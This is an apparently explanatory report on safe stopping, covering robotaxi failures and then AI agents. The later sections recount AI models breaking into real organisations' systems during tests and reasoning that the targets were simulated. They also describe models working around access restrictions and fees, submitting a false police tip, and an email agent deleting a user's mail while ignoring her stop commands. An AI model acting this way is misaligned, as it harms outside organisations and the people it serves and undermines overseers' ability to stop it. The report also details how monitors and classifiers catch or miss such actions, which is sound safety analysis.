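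Reaching the safest place to stop may thus require the most working equipment, which a serious fault can disable. Designers can add backup parts and also have the car pull over early. A car with two power supplies can still steer to the shoulder after one fails, but not after both do. Even if the car acts early, its reserve battery can run out in stop-and-go traffic before it reaches the side of the road.

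The best choice also depends on speed. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a car on a highway that has a minor sensor fault and may move to the hard shoulder. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might halt immediately. Standards are further along for the easy stops. ISO (2024) has published one for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, while Kröger and Brettin cite the part on shoulder stops as a draft.

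After a driverless car stops, somebody has to decide what it does next. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for an emergency stop and describe a remote operator who must choose between leaving the car where it is, sending it back into traffic and moving it slowly to a better place. On a motorway, moving the car from the lane to the shoulder removes a large danger, but the connection may drop during the move, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive on roads where its only possible stop would be unacceptable.

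### Cruise: a pullover with a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

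| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
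| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode that slows it to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after about 20 feet |

After a minor collision, moving out of the lane is usually right, since it protects the people in the car and lets traffic pass. The rule failed here because the car misjudged its situation. According to Cruise, the car classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere better to go.

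Exponent identified no failed hardware or software. The pedestrian was so low and close to the car that its body partly hid her from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Cruise called the first impact unavoidable. But Koopman cites Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

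The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that it should have waited for remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact. The expected-cost rule supports this. Suppose blocking a lane for one more minute does 1 unit of harm and moving with a person under the car does 100,000. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 1 in 100,000, and the chance is far higher than that after the car has hit something that may have been a person.

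Robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of this may have pushed designers towards clearing the lane quickly. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not move. A rule that reduces blocked traffic can increase the danger after a collision, unless the car can tell the two situations apart.

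The wheel-slip detector limited the injury, although it had no information about a pedestrian. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It responded to a simple physical sign that something was wrong, like a pressure limit in a chemical plant. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall filing, as quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

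### Waymo: how requests for help blocked the road

In December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

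Each request for remote help was reasonable by itself. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that the driving system needs no remote help for anything safety-critical or sensitive to delay. That may hold when a single car waits half a minute at a junction, but hundreds of waiting cars can hold up fire engines and ambulances, which makes the delay a hazard.

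A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's fleet in the city at 800 to 1,000 cars. Suppose 900 cars share 20 remote helpers, who each take 30 seconds per request and so can answer 40 requests a minute between them. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, so the fleet makes 15 requests a minute. During the blackout, each car asks after every 12 minutes of driving, so 900 moving cars would make 75 requests a minute, more than the helpers can answer.

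The queue grows until only 480 cars are still driving, because those cars make the 40 requests a minute that the helpers can handle. The other 420 are stopped in the road, and each car waits about ten minutes whenever it asks for help. If the cars asked half as often, the helpers could just keep up. These staffing and request figures are invented, but any team with a fixed capacity has such a limit.

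Chow's rule implies that a car should ask for help less readily as the queue grows. If the car is fairly sure that the junction is clear, it may do better to proceed than to wait ten minutes for help, even if it should ask when help takes 30 seconds. Waymo says it set its confirmation rules during early deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests other possible causes, including lost wireless connections and poor methods for sorting the cars' requests for permission to go. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival wastes time, because a car with permission to go cannot move until the one in front does. Smith also argues that Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4 for a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

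During the blackout, Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. Afterwards it began sending the cars information about regional power failures so they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. Sending fewer confirmation requests directly reduces the overload, but skipping a confirmation also removes a chance to catch a mistake.

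The change for power failures may not help with other citywide disruptions. On July 4, 2026, a traffic jam after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge stalled dozens of Waymo cars (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Several ran out of charge in the jam, and crews had to tow them away.

### Apollo Go: a hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said the failure affected at least 100 cars. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on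 both sides.

How the stop affected passengers depended on the road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a man whose car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), waited ten minutes, reached an agent through the emergency button and walked away. A third said that the emergency calls kept cutting out and that reaching customer service took more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

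The cause remains uncertain. Police reported a suspected system failure, and passengers received messages citing a network problem. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the communication failure as fact and adds that losing the connection triggered a rule to stop on the spot, but cites no official finding. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

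The consequences lasted much longer than the fault. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day, and a few weeks later China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide. Gioino explains that this kept companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to more cities. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that the pause also prompted reviews across the industry. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) says the authorities were allowing permits again by July 23. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, mostly on suburban roads with simpler traffic.

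### Why a hundred stops at once are worse than a hundred separate stops

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each car stops in a traffic lane about once every 1,000 hours, and a recovery crew needs 30 minutes to reach and remove it. On average, one car stops every hour. If the cars fail independently, the chance that more than four need a crew at any given moment is about 1 in 5,800, so the company's four crews seem to be enough.

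Now a shared fault stops 100 cars at the same time.

| | 100 separate stops | 100 stops at once |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which the cars stop | About 100 hours | A few minutes |
| Average time a car blocks its lane | 30 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| Time until the crews remove the last car | 30 minutes after it stops | 12.5 hours |
| Total time for which cars block lanes | 50 hours | 650 hours |

When the cars all stop at once, the same number of stops causes a total blockage 13 times as long. The real figure would probably be higher, because the crews have to drive through the congestion. Clearing all the cars within an hour would take 50 crews, while on an ordinary day an average of half a crew is at work at any given time. The company would not see this risk in its records, because a year of normal operation would include nearly 9,000 single stops and perhaps no mass stop.

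Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but two side by side can close a road. If cars stop at random on 500 short stretches of two-lane road, the expected number of pairs that block both lanes of a stretch is 0.045 with 10 cars and about 5 with 100, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cars. Robotaxis tend to gather on busy streets, so the real figure could be higher, as in North Beach.

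Like the crews, a remote-help team may be large enough to handle independent faults but too small when a common cause makes every car need help at once, just as one cause can disable identical sensors in a plant. If that cause is a failed data link, the remote helpers cannot reach any of the cars, however many helpers are on duty. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who suspect that the "safe stop" in Wuhan did not adequately allow for such a large-scale failure.

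### Did stopping work in Wuhan?

Defenders of an immediate stop have a serious argument, since police reported no injuries in Wuhan. If Baidu could not tell what was wrong, a hundred cars driving on without supervision might have done far more harm than stationary cars with their hazard lights on, which are at least predictable.

However, a hundred stops without an injury is limited evidence of safety. Even if the stops were independent, the result would be compatible with an injury in up to 3 percent of such stops, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The stops were not independent, because they happened on one evening in the same traffic, so the evidence is even weaker. Videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the stopped cars. A similar stop in fog or at rush hour could have injured someone.

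The police count also leaves out people whom the blockage delayed elsewhere, who can be harmed even if no car hits anything. Nobody has reported such a delay from Wuhan, but Tandon and colleagues describe one in Austin, Texas, in 2026, when a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a mass shooting and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered the car away by hand.

It is more useful to compare the Wuhan stop with pulling over than with driving on as normal, as its defenders mostly do. Wang's passenger said that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, which suggests that this car, at least, could still drive. If Zhu is right that the link had failed but the driving software had not, many of the cars may have been able to park on their own. If the fault affected their sensors or driving decisions, stopping immediately was probably the better choice. Outsiders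 cannot tell which happened without Baidu's findings.

### Designing for a fault that every car shares

A car that has lost contact with its operator needs the authority to move out of traffic by itself. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires this in general terms. According to the July commentary on Wuhan, the on-board system must respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A car with working sensors and no sign of a collision can look for a place to park, but the Cruise case shows that a car that has hit something should stay put until a person has checked around and beneath it.

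People at the scene also need a way to move a car. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, but training does not increase the number of responders. Gioino reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, complained after the blackout that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

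Staggering the stops would reduce the number of cars that need a place to park at the same time. Suppose 100 cars lose their data link and each picks a random moment within the next 20 minutes to park. If the link returns after five minutes, about 25 will have stopped. The others will have driven for five minutes without remote help, which is acceptable only if their own sensors and software are sound. Kröger and Brettin note that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles, so the company also has to spread the cars out. Each car could store a short list of parking places, with a limit on how many cars may use each street.

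Reserve staff help when the link between the cars and their remote helpers works but requests surge. In the blackout model, the company would need 38 helpers instead of 20 to answer every request promptly. It could train office staff to fill in and have them first free the cars that block an ambulance route or trap other robotaxis. A company has less reason to keep this reserve if it does not pay for the streets its cars block.

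A company can find out whether these measures work only by testing what happens when many cars fail at once. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews, and roads blocked by driverless cars. In a simulation, engineers could cut the link to the whole fleet at rush hour, then count the cars left in traffic lanes and measure how long the roads stay closed. They should also cut the real link to a few dozen cars on a closed site, since a simulation may be built on the same mistaken assumptions as the cars.

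Regulators need similar information about real stops. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the reporting rules, had pointed out that the text required companies to report a car that failed to reach its minimal risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. Under such a rule, a hundred cars that stopped as designed in the middle of a ring road could all count as successful stops.

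## How an AI agent stops in the middle of a task

A stopped robotaxi affects only the road where it stands, but an AI agent may already have edited files on one computer, placed an order on another and emailed a customer. Stopping undoes none of this, so how safely an agent can stop depends largely on how it worked beforehand.

### What a halted agent leaves behind

An agent that renames a function in 40 files and stops after 25 leaves a program that no longer runs. The program worked before the agent began and would have worked again if the agent had finished, so stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting.

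The agent may also hold a lock, a marker that keeps other programs from changing data while the agent uses it. If the agent halts without releasing the lock, the other programs keep waiting for it to do so. Engineers can instead use a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. But an agent that was only slow may resume after its lease has expired and overwrite another program's changes, so the database should also refuse writes made under an expired lease.

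An agent cannot recall emails or payments once it has sent them. It may also have started other programs, such as a scheduled job, that keep running after it stops.

### Preparing for a halt

Working in small steps limits the damage from a badly timed halt, especially if the agent can undo them. It can move a file to the trash instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. In the renaming example, the agent could edit a copy of the program and replace the original only after the copy passes its tests.

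A checkpoint is a saved record of the work from which the agent, or a successor, can resume. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a halt. If a save takes C minutes, the agent saves every T minutes, and it halts unexpectedly once every M minutes on average, the share of time it loses is about C/T + T/(2M). The second term reflects the half interval of work that a halt destroys on average. The share of time lost is lowest when T is the square root of 2 × C × M. With one-minute saves and a halt every eight hours, the agent should save about every 31 minutes and will lose about 6.5 percent of its time. It should also save before and after any action that is unsafe to repeat, such as a payment, or its successor may do it again.

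Rollback restores an earlier state. Databases offer it through transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent halts in the middle of a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. Restoring a whole backup also discards what other people have done since the backup was made. If an agent starts work on a shop's database at noon and halts at two, restoring the noon copy deletes two hours of orders.

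When there is no earlier state to restore, the agent needs a compensating action, one that offsets the original, such as a refund or a correction. An agent that has taken several steps should normally compensate for them in reverse order. A refund can fail halfway and be retried, so it needs a unique number that lets the payment service recognise and ignore a repeat. Compensation is often incomplete; for example, a refund does not help a customer who has already missed a flight.

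Limits on steps, time and spending stop an agent that does not notice it is making no progress. A hard limit can stop the agent at a bad moment, so it helps to warn the agent at 90 percent of the limit and reserve the rest for cleaning up.

After any halt, people need a report of what the agent finished, what it left half done, what cannot be undone and what is still running. The tools should record each action as it happens, because the agent's own account may be wrong, and an agent that has been killed cannot give one.

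### A database migration halted at step three of five

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move a million customer addresses into a new table. The plan has five steps:

1. Create the new, empty table.
2. Change the shop's software so that it saves every new or corrected address in both tables.
3. Copy the existing addresses in batches of 10,000, with each batch as one transaction.
4. Compare the tables, then switch the software to reading from the new one.
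5. Delete the old addresses.

Before starting, the agent takes a lock that blocks other migrations and tells the staff it will finish by three o'clock. Each batch takes two seconds. The order to stop arrives when the agent has copied 41 batches and 2,000 addresses from the next one.

In an immediate stop, a supervising program kills the agent's process. In a controlled stop, which resembles a category 1 stop for machines, the agent gets up to 30 seconds to reach a clean point before the supervisor kills it.

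| | Immediate stop | Controlled stop |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses copied | 410,000, because the database discards the unfinished batch | 420,000 |
| Record of progress | Ends at batch 41 if the agent saved it with each batch | Ends at batch 42 |
| Lock | Remains until it expires or a person removes it | The agent releases it |
| Message to staff | Still promises three o'clock | The agent corrects it |
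| Report | Staff piece it together from the logs | The agent writes it, and staff can check it against the logs |

The staff can resume copying or undo the first two steps. Customers notice nothing in either case, because the shop still reads the old table, which is complete. To undo the steps, the staff should first stop the software from saving to the new table and then delete that table, since the reverse order would cause errors.

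The plan is safe to interrupt because its only irreversible step comes last. If the agent had deleted each batch from the old table after copying it, an immediate stop would have left the shop unable to find the addresses of 410,000 customers.

A controlled stop leaves less to clean up, but it requires the agent to cooperate. If the agent is deleting customer records at 5,000 a second, it could delete another 150,000 during a 30-second grace period, so the staff should kill the process and accept the leftover lock. A lease and small transactions make this choice easier because part of the cleanup then happens without the agent.

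### When an agent should pause

An agent that weighs expected losses should usually ask before taking an irreversible action. If it is 98 percent sure that nobody uses a table, and rebuilding the table after a mistake would take 500 hours, the expected loss from deleting it is 10 hours. Asking a colleague might take 15 minutes. If the staff could restore the table from the trash in six minutes, the expected loss would be about seven seconds, and the agent should go ahead.

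If an agent asks for approval too often, people learn to approve without reading, just as Therac-25 operators learned to press P to resume treatment whenever the machine paused. The agent can ask less often by collecting its irreversible actions and requesting approval for them together, and it can do other work while it waits.

An agent should also pause when its instructions don't match what it finds. If it was told that a folder holds test data but finds real customers' names there, either the instructions are out of date or the agent is in the wrong place. Either way, it may not have permission to change anything there.

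A block, such as a refused login or a demand for a fee, may be a glitch or somebody's decision. The agent can reasonably retry once to find out which, but it shouldn't look for another route to the same data, because if the block was deliberate, that would override the person who put it there.

Anthropic gives similar guidance in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, and it asks Claude to reduce the delay, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. It asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. When Claude declines all or part of a task, it should do so openly instead of passing off worse work as its best, though it need not always give reasons.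 If it sees no way to do a task as specified, it can report that, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary does not apply.

### Three models that reached real systems

Several Claude models faced that question in the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model broke into the systems of real organisations.

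In each test, a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The models ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic adds to its public products.

The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

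- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.
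- An internal research model, the newest of the three, noticed that the system it had entered had no connection with the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, so the results are consistent with newer models stopping more readily but are only weak evidence for it. The figure of six runs in 141,006 also doesn't measure how often models fail to stop, because the total includes runs in which the model never reached a real system and so had nothing to recognise.

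### How reliable was the stop?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer analysis that made the research model's stop look less reassuring. Researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of these replays. Of the eight other Claude models they tested from the same point, Mythos 5.1 backed off most often, about 14 percent of the time.

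A model that is unlikely to stop at any one point might still be likely to stop eventually. If the research model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within about 120 actions half the time, though it could do a lot of damage in that many actions. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has once found a reason to continue may keep accepting it. Anthropic does not know which description is more accurate.

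The analysis also revised the July explanation that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. When the researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its own actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, it judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the run, it had clearly labelled only about 1 percent as real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

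Reminders helped only briefly. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task did not name, and varied how many turns the model took between the message and the action under study.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Mythos 5's run had nearly 1,900 actions. If a reminder loses half its effect within two turns, a boundary stated only at the start is weak protection for a task that long.

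The models also differed in what would have stopped them. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real and mostly assumed that it had permission, so further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. It acted against the company's system in 69 percent of unedited replays. A notice on the system that access was not allowed lowered this to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A direct message from the operator lowered it to zero. For Mythos 5, one line stating plainly that the system was on the public internet kept it from publishing the software by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 percent of replays.

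### Giving the agent a way to quit

The research model's task became impossible when its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model had no approved way to give up. In another set of replays, Anthropic's researchers told the model that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. It then quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replay began later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The option to quit seems to work best before the agent has started looking for other ways to finish.

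The command an agent uses to stop also has to work. The September analysis disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times but kept looking for a solution between attempts, and it eventually broke into an outsider's system.

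That run ended when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process, and the Mythos 5 run ended when its session timed out. Both limits worked as designed but took effect far too late. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a limit that allows an honest attempt at a hard exercise also allows many hours of harm. Tighter restrictions on what an agent may contact would have helped more than a shorter time limit.

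Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to confirm beforehand that a task is solvable and to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that there is no access. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to work. A claim of no access would then be false, and the model would have to decide what else might be false.

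Newer models do better, but not well enough to be the only safeguard. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The program running the exercise was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

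### Working around restrictions instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

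According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. Persistence also makes an agent useful, because a programmer wants it to try another method when the first one fails. The agent has to distinguish a deliberate restriction from an accidental obstacle, and the difference is rarely explicit on a web page.

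The best-known case probably had a different cause. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description and left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

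These accounts don't suggest that the model met a restriction and worked around it. Filling in a form was a natural example task, but the model failed to pause before an action it could not undo. An interlock outside the model could have forced a pause by letting it fill in any form but requiring a person's approval to submit one. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead removed live web access from its internal evaluations. This is safer while the cause is uncertain, but tests without the live web may miss problems that appear only there.

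### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and kept going after she sent messages telling it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and takes instructions by chat. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the conversation.

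Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to stay within the amount of text a language model can take in at once. According to Yue, her instruction to wait was lost in this step. The request to clean up the inbox evidently remained, and the agent started to delete emails in bulk.

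At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. It stopped only when she ended all its processes there, as she wrote in a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

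The typed commands probably failed because the software treated them as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw ends a run immediately if the user sends one of its preset stop phrases as a separate message. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and accepted punctuation after a phrase. The release notes do not mention Yue, but they suggest that at least two of her three commands were not on the list when she typed them.

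A message that is not on the list goes to the model, but may be delayed. Current versions of OpenClaw let running tools finish and pass the message on before the model's next decision, or in some settings hold it until the whole run is over. The settings in February may have been different. Whenever the message is delivered, it can stop the agent only if the model receives and follows it.

Ending the processes worked because the OpenClaw program turns the model's output into commands to the mail account, and the operating system can end that program whatever the model outputs. Ending the processes did not restore the deleted emails, although Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its trash for 30 days.

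When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The reply is weak evidence of what happened, because her question had just restated the instruction. She would need the command log for a reliable account.

### Keeping the stop apart from the part that failed

In Yue's case, the rule to wait existed only as text in the model's context, and compaction removed it. Her commands then had to pass through the software and model that were already misbehaving. Opus 4.6 had a similar problem when its abort command depended on faulty test software. Chemical plants avoid this by giving the shutdown system its own sensors and valves, and an agent's stop mechanism needs to be similarly separate.

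Yue could have enforced the rule to wait through the mail account's permissions. If she had given the agent read-only access, it could have made suggestions but could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot the rule. She could then have allowed it to delete only the messages on a single list she had approved.

A stop by phone can also be separate if it goes to the mail provider instead of the agent. Withdrawing the agent's access to the account works wherever the agent is running and however many copies there are. However, it doesn't affect the agent's other accounts, and it may not take effect immediately, since some services honour an access token (a temporary digital key) until it expires. Ending the process covers all the accounts at once but misses work that the agent has started elsewhere, so preparing both methods is worthwhile.

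OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to run the command that ends any background processes it has started. This is convenient while the agent is working properly, but it is a weak point when the agent is not, because the user then needs another way to find and end those processes.

### Withdrawing authority in steps

An operator who doubts an agent does not have to choose between full authority and none. The supervisor of the migration agent, for example, could take away its permissions in this order:

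| What the agent loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Permanent deletion, sending and paying | Copy addresses and undo its own changes |
| All new changes | Undo its changes, release its lock and write a report |
| All remaining changes | Read the data and write a report |
| Its credentials and its process | Nothing |

The order matters because an agent that loses all write access at once cannot release its lock. If the agent may be causing harm deliberately or quickly, the supervisor should skip to the last row, since the agent can misuse even permission to undo changes.

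Proposals from 2026 contain parts of such a scheme. Sharma and Shah's six-action architecture is a design without test results. Anthropic has deployed two simpler versions. In the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, a classifier checks each proposed action that the user has not already allowed. If the classifier denies an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide. In August, Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its own evaluations. According to Anthropic, when this classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

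Anthropic tested auto mode on the records of the three July incidents. Auto mode would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial but kept gathering information, and the research model rarely tried again. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. Taking away one permission may lead an agent to look for a substitute, which is a reason to offer it a way to quit at the same time.

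Three denials in a row is a poor trigger when denials are rare. If each action had the same independent chance of denial, this rule would alert the user to Mythos 5 after about 7 actions, Opus 4.7 after about 11, and the research model after about 3,100, more than twice the length of its run. A rule of three denials within any 50 actions would alert the user to the research model in 69 percent of 50-action stretches. It would flag a harmless agent that the classifier wrongly denied once in a hundred actions in 1.4 percent of them. Real denials come in clusters, so the exact figures would differ.

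The trigger should also depend more on what the agent does than on how it explains its actions. Anthropic tested another monitor, which reviews records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept describing the environment as simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when it couldn't read the reasoning.

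These tests measure whether a classifier notices harmful actions and, in a few replays, what the model does next, but not whether withdrawing authority in steps leaves less damage than ending the task at once. An operator could test this by running the migration many times on a copy of the database, stopping it at random moments using each method, and counting the lost addresses, leftover locks and hours of repair.

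## Reduced service in hosted AI models, announced and hidden

Most users of a large AI model reach it over the internet. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the provider's computers. The provider can therefore replace, weaken or withdraw it while users have little but its answers to judge by. In June 2026, Anthropic did all three with one product within four days.

Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, is the same model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards for general use. At launch, Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

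### Falling back to a weaker model

The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 if a classifier detected cybersecurity, biology or chemistry content, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened and reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback.

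When a classifier triggers, the web and phone apps pass the request to Opus and show a notice that names the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. Refusal is a sensible default here because there may be nobody to read a notice when one program calls another, and a refusal makes the developer decide what happens next.

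An average of under 5 percent is a poor guide to what a particular user gets. It could mean that everyone falls back once in 20 sessions, or that one user in 20 always does. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers, and Anthropic published one of its own:

| What the model was asked to do | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
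| All sessions in Anthropic's early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks | 21% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

At first, biologists who used Fable 5 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8, which was still much better than getting no answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Vals AI measured 93 percent accuracy when Opus answered the questions Fable 5 refused and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures.

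### The safety margin

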